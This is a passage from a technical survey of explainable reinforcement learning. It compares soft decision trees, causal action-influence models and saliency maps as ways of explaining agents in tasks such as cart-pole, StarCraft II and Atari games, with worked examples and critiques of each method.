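Even the single path can mislead, because the most probable leaf may lie beyond the less probable branch. Suppose the top branching point gives the left branch a probability of 55%, which two leaves share equally, and the right branch 45%, nearly all of which goes to one leaf. The most probable leaf is then on the right, with about 43%. A larger β makes such cases rarer. In the cart-pole example, raising β to 10 gives leaf D a path probability of 0.88, and the average then also favours a push to the right.

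### Training the tree

CART chooses one threshold at a time and never revisits it. Frosst and Hinton instead fix the size of the tree in advance and adjust all its weights, biases and leaf probabilities together by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. For one training example, the loss is

L(x) = −Σ Pˡ(x) Σ Tₖ log Qₖˡ

The outer sum runs over the leaves l and the inner one over the actions k. Pˡ is the leaf's path probability, Qₖˡ is the probability the leaf gives to action k, and Tₖ is the target probability from the network. (The formula in the 2017 paper has an extra logarithm and a misplaced minus sign, but this is the quantity its text describes.) If the network gives a push to the right a probability of 1, the loss in the example is 1.51, and leaf C accounts for 1.19 of it. Training can reduce the loss by raising the probability that C gives to a right push, or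 by changing the filters so that states like this one go to D.

Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for uneven use of the two branches because, without it, some branching points sent almost every example to one side, where the sigmoid is so flat that training could no longer adjust them. They halved the penalty at each level down the tree, since a branching point near the bottom may have good reason to divide its few examples unevenly.

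Soft decision trees are more accurate when their training targets include a neural network's predictions. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a tree of depth eight got 94.45% right when it learned from the true labels. A similar tree got 96.76% when the target included the network's predictions, but it still made about four times as many errors as the network, which got 99.21%. On positions from the board game Connect Four, using a network's predictions raised a tree's accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60%.

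### Reading the filters as pictures

An image filter has one weight per pixel, so it can be drawn as an image. In a digit tree of depth four, one of the lowest branching points only had to separate 3s from 8s. Its filter picked out the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8, which is a reason a person might give for telling them apart. Frosst and Hinton interpreted the top filter in their Connect Four tree as separating games played at the edges of the board from those played in the centre.

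Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to reinforcement learning in a workshop paper, *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies in Soft Decision Trees*. They distilled the policy of a deep network trained on the Mario AI benchmark, a platform game, into soft trees. They then inspected the filters from the top of the tree down to show which inputs led to which distributions over actions during an episode. Nowé (2025), one of the co-authors, describes the filters in the lecture slides *When RL and Control meet* as showing important regions of the state, and classifies the method as feature importance.

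A picture of important regions may show that the squares ahead of Mario have large weights, but not which objects in those squares would change the action. The filter also adds up the contributions of all the squares, so a brick in one place can offset an enemy in another, and no single square determines which branch is more likely.

*Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) also distinguishes the soft tree's filters, which highlight which features matter, from a newer method that extracts rules about the features' values. One Mario rule in Nowé's slides is to move right if one square holds a brick and another holds a red coin. To limit the number of rules, the method treats actions with nearly equal probabilities as interchangeable. In a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the top right corner, two rules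 roughly described the policy: go right until the last column, then go up. It took seven rules to steer around a patch of mud near the centre.

The Mario trees also played worse than the network. Bewley (2020) reports in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* that their average reward levelled off at about 30% below the network's as the trees grew. Going from depth six to depth seven brought no gain, though it roughly doubles the amount to read, from 63 branching points in a full tree to 127. Bewley attributes the plateau to training the trees to agree with the network but judging them by reward. The trees also learned by plain imitation, which has the weakness that DAgger was designed to fix.

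In their survey, Puiutta and Veith chose to describe Liu and colleagues' older Linear Model U-Trees in detail rather than the Mario trees, because the soft trees didn't offer rule extraction and it was "not clear" whether they adequately explained the policy they copied. They don't elaborate on this doubt, but it is reasonable, since a tree that scores 30% lower than the network must differ from it in ways that matter to the game. Coppens and colleagues claimed only "preliminary steps" towards interpreting the policy.

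### Soft and hard trees on the same task

Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning with Soft Decision Trees*, cite the Mario trees as a case where reward alone doesn't show how well a copy explains the original. They compared soft and hard trees on reward, agreement with the network, and size. Their cart-pole network had 38,531 parameters and scored the maximum of 200 in each of 100 test episodes. They recorded it for 750 episodes and balanced the data so that left and right pushes were equally common, which gave them 148,452 state-action pairs. They then trained soft and hard trees of every depth from two to nine on these pairs.

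Both kinds of tree could match the network's score. Every hard tree except the one of depth three reached 200, as did the soft trees of depths two to five and seven, within the margin of error. The smallest soft tree to average 200 had a depth of three and 52 adjustable numbers. The smallest hard tree had six, an input and a threshold for each of its three questions. This count leaves out the hard tree's four leaf actions, but including them would hardly change the comparison. On this task, the soft tree's extra flexibility made the explanation longer without improving the score.

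Dahlin and colleagues drew the depth-three soft tree with a coloured square for each weight. They read the top branching point as depending mostly on the pole's angle, and seven of the eight leaves each clearly favoured one push direction. The tree's agreement with its network is harder to judge. They measured it on an evenly spaced grid of states and found no obvious link between a soft tree's agreement and its reward, which they suspect is because the grid contains many states the network rarely meets. The grid also limits both velocities to between −0.05 and 0.05, while a single push in this environment changes the cart's velocity by about 0.2, so most states in a real episode are outside the grid.

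The case for soft trees was stronger on Mountain Car. The network had 1,419 parameters, and the training set had 167,085 pairs from 1,500 episodes. The best soft tree, with a depth of five and 190 parameters, roughly matched the network, while hard trees needed a depth of at least seven and 330 parameters. Soft trees deeper than five agreed with the network less often, which Dahlin and colleagues attributed to overfitting.

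The soft tree needs fewer branching points because its boundaries can slant. With two inputs, position and velocity, each of its branching points divides a flat map of the states along a slanted line, whereas a hard tree has to approximate that line with many small horizontal and vertical steps. A person can see the whole policy on such a map, but not when there are more than a few inputs.

### Growing a tree only where it is needed

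A full soft tree doubles in size with each level, even where a shallow branch would be enough. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025) let some branches grow deeper than others. Their acting policy is a network that sets a home heat pump to one of five levels, based on the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the lowest indoor temperature the residents find comfortable. Its reward falls as discomfort and electricity costs rise.

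The method starts by training the top branching point on all the data and dividing the examples between its two branches. It then finds the leaf whose distribution is furthest from the one derived from the network's Q-values and replaces it with a new branching point, trained only on the examples that reach it. It repeats this step until the tree reaches a set size. As in CART, each branching point stays fixed once it is trained, so a late change near the top can't disrupt everything below it. Van Puyvelde and colleagues encountered that problem when they trained all the branching points together.

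Van Puyvelde and colleagues compared full and uneven trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 branching points, training on two months of data and testing on another 14 days. Given enough branching points, the uneven trees came closer to the network's average daily reward than full trees of the same size. The evidence is a set of box plots from one simulated building, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The researchers call the trees easier to interpret because they assume that fewer branching points make a tree easier to read, but they didn't test this on people. Each branching point starts out as a weighted sum of all four inputs, so to get plain rules they keep only the input with the largest weight after training.

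### Can a person read the result?

A weighted sum can be easy to read when only a few weights matter. Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *CDT*, quote a well-known rule for balancing the cart-pole, which is to push right if three times the pole's angle plus its angular velocity is above zero, and left otherwise. One soft branching point can express that rule exactly, using a filter in which only two weights matter. A filter for an MNIST image has 784 weights, and the path to one leaf in a tree of depth eight involves more than 6,000. Drawing filters as pictures helps only if the inputs have a natural layout. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) adds that if other network layers process the inputs before they reach the tree, a separate explanation method must interpret those layers' output.

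Large weights can also be a poor guide to importance, because a weight depends on the units of its input. Weights are only safe to compare if the inputs are on a common scale. In the worked example, the pole's angle has five times the weight of the angular velocity, but it contributes 1.0 to the top score while the angular velocity contributes 0.6. In Mountain Car, the car's position has a range of 1.8 and its velocity a range of only 0.14, so with equal weights, position could move the score about 13 times as far.

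Hardening replaces the weighted sum at each soft branching point with a question about one input. The usual procedure, from Silva and colleagues (2019), keeps the input with the largest weight and converts the bias into a threshold. The top branching point in the example becomes "does the pole lean to the right?". If the pole leans right by 0.05 radians but is swinging back at 0.5, with the cart motionless at the centre, the soft score is 10 × 0.05 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5. That score favours the left-hand branch, but the hardened tree takes the right-hand one.

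Ding and colleagues measured what this does to whole trees. They copied hand-written controllers for the cart-pole and LunarLander, using 10,000 episodes of each, and trained every kind of tree five times. The averages for the soft trees were:

| Task and tree depth | Agreement, soft | Agreement, hardened | Reward, soft | Reward, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, 2 | 94.1% | 49.7% | 500.0 | 39.9 |
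| Cart-pole, 4 | 94.3% | 50.1% | 500.0 | 40.4 |
| LunarLander, 4 | 85.4% | 54.8% | 58.2 | −237.1 |
| LunarLander, 7 | 88.9% | 62.7% | 194.2 | −233.4 |

The hardened cart-pole trees are easy to read but useless as descriptions of the controller, because 50% agreement is no better than chance when there are only two possible pushes. Ding and colleagues' own design loses less when hardened. It uses one small tree to compute a few intermediate features and another to choose the action from them. One version kept the full cart-pole score after hardening and agreed with the controller on 89.0% of states, though its intermediate features are still weighted sums of all the inputs. In LunarLander, the score of their best fully hardened tree fell from 199.5 to 7.1.

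Other researchers avoid this kind of hardening. *SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a soft tree to choose among a robot's skills. It cites Ding and colleagues' result and trains a new hard tree to imitate the soft one. This works well enough when the soft tree is the acting policy, but if the soft tree were already a copy of a network, the hard tree would be a copy of a copy. The bridge-maintenance work also trains its soft tree as the acting policy. It makes each branching point send an input only one way, while still weighing several of the input's features, and then prunes the tree.

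Another problem with soft trees that stay soft is that repeated training gives different explanations. Ding and colleagues trained three LunarLander trees of depth five with the same settings, and all three agreed with the controller on 96% to 98% of test states. But when the researchers calculated how much each input mattered over the same recorded episode, the results differed considerably between trees. This happened with all three methods they used: adding up the filters along the path, giving more weight to the more decisive branches, and measuring how the output responds to small changes in the input. Someone who trained only one tree would not have seen this disagreement.

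The LunarLander controller can be written as a decision tree, so Ding and colleagues could also compare the copies with the original's structure. On their measure of distance between two trees' weights, copies of depth four were on average 0.50 from one another, 0.84 from the controller they had learned from, and 0.92 from trees with random weights. The copies chose the controller's action about 85% of the time, but their filters were hardly closer to its decision boundaries than random ones. Ding and colleagues conclude that imitation with trees of this kind is not suitable for interpreting the original agent. They didn't test the method on a neural network, which would have had no original tree to compare the copies with.

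## How does a causal model answer "why" and "why not" questions?

A causal model represents the effects of an agent's actions, so it can help answer questions about actions the agent didn't take as well as those it did. A tree that copies the agent's policy can show which inputs led to an action, but it contains no information about the action's effects.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that determine some of them from the others. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the example of a robot that fetches coffee. The variables are the robot's location, whether it is wet, whether it has an umbrella, whether it has coffee, whether the user has coffee, and whether it is raining. Rain is exogenous, meaning its value comes from outside the model. The others are endogenous, because the robot's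 actions can influence them.

Each endogenous variable X has an equation of the form

X = F(the variables that directly affect X).

For instance, the user has coffee if the robot has coffee and is in the right place. In a diagram of the model, arrows run from "robot has coffee" and "robot's location" to "user has coffee". The arrows point one way because taking the coffee away from the robot leaves the user without any, but giving the user a cup from elsewhere doesn't give the robot coffee. A correlation between the two variables would not show this difference.

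To work out a counterfactual, one sets a variable to a different value and recalculates every variable that depends on it. Roughly, facts caused an event if changing them in this way would have prevented it. An explanation then consists of the causes that the listener doesn't already know.

### Action influence models

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) adapted this framework to reinforcement learning. In its action influence model, arrows are labelled with actions, and a variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it. Variables with no outgoing arrows represent rewards.

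The main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build a base, train soldiers and destroy the opponent's forces. The agent sees nine state variables and has four actions: build a supply depot, build a barracks, train marines, or attack. In the causal graph, arrows run from the numbers of depots and barracks to the number of allied units. Both arrows are labelled "train marines" because the effect occurs only when the agent takes that action. The number of allied units in turn affects the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed, which are the rewards.

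An explanation takes three stages:

1. A person draws the graph, which shows what affects what under each action but contains no numbers.
2. While the agent trains, the algorithm stores every step it takes, including the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It then fits a regression for each equation to random samples of these steps. A step in which the agent built a depot updates only the depot equation, which predicts the number of depots from the number of workers.
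3. When someone asks about an action, the algorithm starts at the variable that the action directly changes and follows the arrows until it reaches the rewards.

Madumal and colleagues argue that drawing the arrows by hand is much easier than specifying the equations, and that data can show whether the arrows are right. The equations only have to be accurate enough to support an explanation, not to simulate the game.

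A full causal chain from an action to its rewards can be too long to read, so the answer to a "why" question includes only the variable that the action changes, the variables just before the rewards, and the rewards themselves. This choice is based on psychological research showing that people treat the goal as the most important part of explaining an action. A reward is only a number, so the variables just before it are used to describe the goal in a way people can understand.

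For a "why not" question, the algorithm builds one chain for the action the agent took and another for the action the person asked about. It keeps only the values that differ. (The printed definition asks for values that the two chains share, but the accompanying text and example keep the differences.)

### Why a supply depot and not a barracks?

In the worked example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 allied units. It has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. It builds a supply depot, and someone asks why it didn't build a barracks.

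The chain for the depot runs from depots to allied units to destroyed units and buildings. The chain for the barracks runs from barracks to allied units and then to the same two goals. Next, the algorithm uses the equations to find the conditions under which building a barracks would have been the best choice. The result is the same state, except with 3 supply depots. The algorithm then removes everything the two cases share, which leaves only the number of depots, S. In the actual case S = 1, and in the counterfactual one S = 3.

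A sentence template turns this into the answer that building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more supply depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

The example doesn't show how the 3 was calculated. It is presumably the depot equation's prediction for 12 workers, since the number of workers is that equation's only input. The finished sentence leaves out both numbers, so the person who asked doesn't learn that the agent was two depots short, which is the most specific result the model produced.

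### Predicting the agent's next action

Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people. They also checked by computer whether the equations could predict an agent's next action, reasoning that a model that fails at this would be of no use to a person either.

The prediction algorithm puts the current state into every equation, compares each predicted value with the variable's actual value, and picks the action belonging to the equation with the largest gap. In the StarCraft example, the depot equation gives 3 where the actual number is 1, a gap of 2. If the barracks equation gives the actual number, 2, its gap is 0, so the algorithm ranks building a depot above building a barracks. The justification is that a good agent will do whatever most improves its situation. Madumal and colleagues describe this as an approximation.

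They tested it on six tasks, with agents trained by six different algorithms and with three kinds of regression for the equations. The figures are the percentage of actions predicted correctly over 100 episodes after training:

| Task | Agent's training algorithm | Linear regression | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | A2C | 94.7 | 91.8 | 91.4 |
| Cart-pole | Policy gradient | 83.8 | 81.6 | 86.0 |
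| Mountain Car | DQN | 69.7 | 57.8 | 69.6 |
| LunarLander | Double DQN | 68.4 | 63.7 | 72.1 |
| Taxi | SARSA | 68.2 | 74.2 | 67.9 |
| BipedalWalker | PPO | 56.9 | 56.4 | 56.7 |

Linear regression was usually good enough, and fitting it took less than 0.15 seconds on every task. All the results are well above random guessing, which would get 50% in the cart-pole, 25% in LunarLander and StarCraft, and about 17% in Taxi, which has six actions. But always naming the agent's most frequent action might also beat random guessing, and the test doesn't include that baseline. The algorithm as printed also compares raw gaps, so a variable that runs into the hundreds could outweigh a count of barracks unless someone rescales it.

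Madumal and colleagues attribute the weak result in BipedalWalker, a two-legged walking robot, to its continuous actions, which their model can't handle accurately. They also acknowledge that someone has to supply the graph in advance, and that their StarCraft model assumes linear relationships among only nine variables. The review *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) also criticizes the need to supply a graph and calls the structural equations' predictions poor.

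### Distal explanations: adding a copy of the policy

*Distal Explanations*, a later paper by the same team, identifies a more basic problem. The structural equations model the environment, not the agent's policy, so an explanation built on them shows "why an action would be a good idea", which may not be why the agent chose it.

To solve this, they added a surrogate decision tree trained on the agent's recorded states and actions. They limited it to as many leaves as the agent has actions, so the cart-pole tree contains only one test. To explain an action, the algorithm collects the tests on the path to the action's leaf, then discards any variable that isn't on the action's causal chain.

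In one StarCraft example, the tree bases the choice to build a supply depot on there being 4 allied units and 1 barracks. The causal chain for building a depot passes through allied units but not barracks, so the explanation mentions only the 4 allied units and the goal of destroying units and buildings. The researchers consider the number of barracks causally irrelevant to the action. It is irrelevant to the depot's effects, but the tree used it to choose the depot. Filtering by the causal chain can therefore remove part of the reason for the choice, which the tree was supposed to supply.

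For "why not" questions, the algorithm moves a value just past one of the tree's thresholds and checks whether the tree's action changes. In another state there are 3 barracks, and the tree's action is to build a depot because there are more than 2. Lowering the number to 1.99 changes the action to building a barracks, so the answer contrasts 3 barracks with 1.99. This contrast comes from a model of the agent's choices, whereas the original action influence model used a model of the game to contrast numbers of depots.

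The other addition deals with actions that make later actions possible. The team collected 240 explanations of StarCraft agents from 30 people, and references to future actions were the third most common element. One person wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. A small recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, learns from the agent's history which later action (the researchers call it the "distal action") the current one enables. The explanation for training marines can then add that doing so enables an attack.

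The small trees predicted the agents' actions more accurately than the equations did on all six tasks. In Mountain Car, accuracy rose from 69.7% with the best of the three regressions to 88.7% with the small trees. It rose from 86.0% to 96.8% in the cart-pole, but only from 72.1% to 72.8% in LunarLander. In BipedalWalker, the small trees were 68.0% accurate. Removing the limit on tree size made little difference on most tasks, and in StarCraft it reduced accuracy from 97.4% to 86.0%.

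An improvement was to be expected, since the tree, unlike the equations, learned from the agent's choices. But the tree also brings back the problems of surrogates. It learns from steps recorded during training, when the policy was still changing, so some of its examples may show choices the finished agent would no longer make. The graphs are still drawn by hand, which the researchers concede may not be feasible for larger problems.

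### Learning the graph from experience

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) uses an algorithm to find the arrows, which run from the current state and action to the next state and to outcomes such as a crash. For example, the algorithm draws an arrow from the lander's angle to its next horizontal speed if the angle still helps predict that speed once all the other current variables are known. Requiring stronger evidence for each arrow leaves fewer of them, which makes the graph easier to read but its predictions less accurate.

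A neural network then learns each variable's equation, using only the variables with arrows into that variable. The network gives each of these inputs a weight that depends on the action, and the input's arrow counts for a particular action only if that weight is above a threshold. Because the action is an input to the equation, this method doesn't require a separate equation for each action, and it also works for continuous actions such as throttle settings.

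To explain an action, the algorithm simulates the next few steps and highlights every causal chain from the current state to the rewards. The agent's policy picks the actions after the first one. In LunarLander, one chain shows that the engines change the lander's velocities, which then change its angle and distance from the target. In Build-Marine, a StarCraft task that rewards the agent for each marine it produces within 15 minutes, the chain explains why the agent builds supply depots. Barracks require a depot, and the number of depots limits the number of marines.

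The algorithm can find an arrow only if the data contain evidence for it. In Build-Marine, it found no arrow from workers to money, although more workers collect minerals faster. Yu and colleagues explain that the agent had not tried building extra workers often enough to reveal the connection. In LunarLander, after 150,000 recorded steps, the algorithm found no arrow from any variable to whether the lander comes to rest. The missing arrows show only that the recorded flights contained too little evidence about what makes the lander rest, so they don't support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that coming to rest is not an important consideration in the agent's policy.

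On an artificial task with known causal arrows and deliberately misleading correlations, the method recovered 99.3% of the dependencies. Searching for a separate graph for each action recovered 97.0%, and using the learned weights without the independence tests recovered 90.0%. In Build-Marine, using the weights alone produced false explanations, such as that the number of supply depots naturally grows with time.

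The main limit is that a person must first divide the state into meaningful variables. Yu and colleagues' method finds the causal links between variables automatically, but they still had to reduce the hundreds of variables that the StarCraft interface supplies to six, including the numbers of workers and barracks.

### The effects of an action and the reason for choosing it

Suppose three programs play the simplified StarCraft game, and all three build a supply depot in the state with 12 workers and 1 depot. The first is a trained neural network, the second looks up its move in a table, and the third builds a depot every two minutes regardless of the state. With the same graph and equations, an action influence model gives the same reason for all three, that the player needs more depots to destroy more enemies. This is false for the third program, because it would have built the depot even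 if it already had ten.

The model also produces reasons for bad moves. Attacking is on a path to the rewards, so if someone asks why an agent attacked with two marines, the answer is that it did so to destroy units and buildings. This makes the mistake sound sensible to someone trying to find out why the agent lost.

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, sets out to explain why an agent takes specific actions. It learns a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action, then scores each input by how strongly it affects the prediction. The agent's policy isn't part of the scoring formula. The predictions are very accurate, with a correlation of 0.994, and the scores vary 82% less than random ones. These results show how well the method models the environment and how stable its scores are, but they aren't evidence about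 how the agent makes decisions.

The objection needs one qualification for models fitted to an agent's own experience, because their equations mix the rules of the game with the agent's habits. No rule of StarCraft requires a player with 12 workers to have 3 depots. If the depot equation predicts 3, that is because of how the agent played during training. This mixing may be part of why the equations predicted the agent's moves so well. Two agents with different habits could get different equations and different explanations. But once the equations are fixed, the computation that produced a particular choice no longer affects the answer.

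The best reply to the objection is that reinforcement learning selects actions by their effects. A network learns to build depots because building them led to higher returns during training, so the effects are part of the explanation even if nothing in the network represents them. Biologists similarly explain a hare's white winter coat by pointing out that it hides the hare from predators, without describing anything inside the hare.

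Yu and colleagues can make a stronger version of this reply, because they also used their causal model to train agents. The policy practised on simulated steps generated by the model, and it performed about as well as policies trained with denser, unreadable models. In Build-Marine, those simulations couldn't show extra workers bringing in more money, because the model had no such arrow. The missing arrow therefore helps explain why the agent might undervalue workers. (The reply doesn't cover their LunarLander example, where they fitted the model after the policy was already trained.)

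The causal model's answer explains why training favoured a kind of action, but not what triggered that action in a given state. If depots tended to be useful at certain times in the game, training could have produced a network that responds to the number of depots or one that responds to the game clock. Both would have earned high returns, and the causal model gives the same explanation for both. Even when a policy was trained inside the causal model, a separate neural network chooses the actions afterwards.

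However, a direct test would distinguish the two networks. The explanation in the StarCraft example implies that the agent would have built a barracks if it had 3 depots. Anyone with access to the network can check this by giving it that state and seeing what it does. Neither the explanation procedure nor the prediction algorithm of Madumal and colleagues includes this test.

### Causal models that include the agent

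Several researchers have since built causal models of the agent's behaviour or reasoning as well as its surroundings. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, experiment on the running policy. They add a small random nudge to every action before it takes effect, record the whole episode, and see how the total reward changes. Then they fit a model with only two variables, a cause Z and the total reward Y:

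Y = αZ + noise.

Z is a score computed from the whole episode, with a learned contribution from each variable at each moment. Training searches for a score that responds to the nudges as the real system does, so that a nudge that raises Z also raises the reward by the predicted amount. Plotting the contributions shows which states and actions go with success or failure, and when.

In one test, the agent had to swing a pendulum upright. The method showed that one policy received more reward when swinging the pendulum clockwise than anticlockwise. Because the task is symmetrical and the starting positions were evenly spread, this difference must come from the policy, so a model of the pendulum alone could not have revealed it. For another policy, the method indicated that more negative torque near the top would help, and recordings showed that this policy did often let the pendulum tip over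 in the positive direction.

Kekić and colleagues also studied a simulated robot arm that plays table tennis. The robot tended to earn low rewards when it swung forward too early, or when the ball landed near the net or travelled towards the outer edge of the table. The positions of 400 missed balls fitted this pattern. These results explain why a policy succeeds or fails over a whole episode, but not why it chose one action over another. The method is designed for continuous actions, and the proof that its solution is unique covers only a limited class of systems.

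*CausalXRL* (2026) focuses more on individual choices. It records 200 episodes of a trained agent and learns causal models meant to predict the agent's behaviour, in tasks that include LunarLander, cart-pole and a two-player version of Pong. The paper describes these models as surrogates of the policy's behaviour and does not claim that they recover the network's internal computations. A surrogate is more directly connected to the agent than a model of the game is, but its explanations depend on how well it matches the policy.

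For agents that plan, a causal model can represent the actual calculation. Nashed and Goldman (2022), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, start from the standard equation for the value of a state:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

T is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, R is the reward for that step, and the sum covers all possible next states. The causal graph has a variable for each probability, reward and value, with arrows that follow the equation. The algorithm looks for a set of these variables whose values, if changed, would have changed the chosen action. If a self-driving car waits behind a truck, the cause might be the low probability of passing safely or the penalty for trying. Another graph identifies which features of the current state were responsible.

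Here the causes are steps in the agent's own reasoning, so the objection about modelling the environment doesn't apply. For problems with a fixed number of steps, Nashed and Goldman prove that the graph preserves the cause-and-effect relationships in that reasoning. Larger problems require approximations, which *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, 2025) compares with the exact method. For settings where several agents interact, *Causal Explanations for Stochastic Sequential Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that doesn't specify a graph. The method samples many alternative versions of events from a model that predicts future states, then ranks the possible causes of a decision.

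The exact guarantee depends on knowing the calculation that produced the action. That calculation is known for a planner that solves the value equation, but a neural network trained by trial and error usually doesn't solve that equation when it acts. Applying the same graph to such a network would explain how a planner would have made the decision, not how the network made it.

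## What does a saliency map show about an agent?

Saliency maps score each part of a network's input by its influence on the output, and usually display the scores as bright and dark areas over the input image. Researchers have tried them mainly on agents that play Atari games from screen images.

### Gradient maps

A gradient map gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the output changes when that pixel changes by a tiny amount. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, describe it as a linear approximation of the Q-value around the current screen s₀:

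Q(s, a) ≈ w·s + b, where w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s₀

The list w has one entry per pixel. A pixel with a large entry needs only a small change to alter the Q-value.

Gradient-based saliency maps are quick to compute but often hard to read. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to the kind of change a gradient measures. Brightening one pixel and darkening its neighbour may raise a Q-value sharply, even though the resulting picture never occurs in the game. A gradient also measures only the effect of tiny changes, whereas someone studying a Pong agent probably wants to know what would happen if the network couldn't see the ball.

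### Blurring a patch and running the network again

Greydanus and colleagues therefore make a larger change that still has a visual meaning. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the network on the current frame and record its outputs, one number per action. (These are the numbers that the network's last step converts into action probabilities.)
2. Blur a small patch of the frame.
3. Run the network on the altered frame and record the new outputs.
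4. Subtract the new outputs from the old ones, square the differences, add them up and take half the total. This is the patch's score.
5. Move to the next patch and repeat until the patches cover the frame.

The formula for the altered frame is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask M is close to 1 at the centre of the patch and fades towards 0 around it, so the blur has no hard edge. The blur mostly makes the position of things in the patch less certain. A grey square would be simpler, but it would add edges and a colour that the network might react to.

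Suppose a network has two actions, left and right, and its outputs are (2, 1). Blurring the ball changes them to (1, 1.5). The differences are 1 and −0.5, their squares are 1 and 0.25, and half the total is 0.625. The blur also makes right the more likely action, because the probability of going left falls from 0.73 to 0.38.

But a score of 0.625 can also come from a blur that strengthens the preference. If the outputs had changed to (3, 0.5), the score would be the same, although the probability of going left would have risen to 0.92. If both outputs had risen by 2, to (4, 3), the score would be 4, although the probabilities would not have changed. A bright patch shows only that the blur changed the outputs, which is less than most readers will assume.

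The frames in these experiments measure 80 by 80 pixels. With one patch every five pixels, a map has 256 scores, each of which requires an extra run of the network. The agents also estimate the value of each state, so the researchers made a second map from half the squared change in that estimate. They show the action map in blue and the value map in red.

### Removing objects, and focusing on one action

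Iyer and colleagues remove whole objects instead of blurring patches. Their program finds each object by comparing the screen with stored pictures, covers it with the background colour, and computes

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a).

This score keeps its sign. An object gets a positive score if removing it lowers the Q-value, as with a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man, and a negative score if removing it raises the Q-value, as with a ghost. The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance what counts as an object.

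A change in the Q-value can also reflect how good the whole position is, which may have little to do with the choice of move. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the trap, but removing it makes every white move much worse, so the earlier methods mark it as important. Those methods also mark a black pawn whose removal improves a different move but does not affect the chosen one.

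Their method, SARFA, combines two quantities. The first, Δp, is the fall in the chosen action's share after a softmax, the standard formula for turning a list of values into shares that add up to 1. The second is K = 1/(1 + D), where D measures how much the balance among the other actions has shifted. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp)

The SARFA score is high only if the change lowers the chosen action's value relative to the others and leaves the others in roughly the same order. With two actions there is only one alternative, so D is 0 and K is 1. If the outputs in the earlier example are treated as Q-values, the change from (2, 1) to (1, 1.5) gets a SARFA score of 0.52. The change to (4, 3), which had the highest score under the blur method, gets 0.

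The complaint about the white queen relies on a human reading of the position, though. The queen is irrelevant to the tactic, but it may still matter to Stockfish's calculation. One of the tests of SARFA has the same problem. Three strong players marked the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched their choices better than the earlier methods' maps did. But Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that this measures agreement with human reasoning, not with the agent's.

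### Attention inside the acting network

The methods so far work on a finished agent, but attention maps come from a module that designers build into the network before training. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) places this module between the layers that process the image and the layers that choose the action. The module assigns a weight to each location on the screen and multiplies the features from that location by the weight. Drawing the weights over the frame produces the map.

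The module didn't make the agent play worse. Over five training runs per game, the average score in Breakout was 624 with the module and 618 without it, and in Ms. Pac-Man it was 5,421 with the module and 4,874 without it. The maps were coarse. A second design produced much sharper maps but lower scores, including 866 in Beam Rider, where the ordinary network scored 6,949.

Nikulin and colleagues also compared the maps with recordings of where human players looked. On a measure where chance is zero, the sharper design averaged −0.14 in Ms. Pac-Man and −0.23 in Space Invaders, although they write that all the models did better than chance. Even a better match would have revealed little about the network, since an agent doesn't need to look where people look.

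An advantage of an attention map is that the network uses its weights to choose the action. The weights show how strongly the network passes on the features from each location, but not what the later layers do with those features. The later layers may not use all of them.

### What Greydanus and colleagues read from their maps

Greydanus and colleagues made saliency videos of three agents that played better than humans, using three episodes of 2,000 frames for each. They watched the videos and noted the strategies that stood out.

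The Pong agent won more than 95% of its games against the built-in opponent, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. From the saliency maps, the researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that works because the game is deterministic, and that it had overfitted to this one opponent. As the ball approached, the agent's own paddle was bright on the maps and almost everything else was dark, including the ball. After the winning shot, only the ball was bright. When the researchers had only watched ordinary video, they had thought that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

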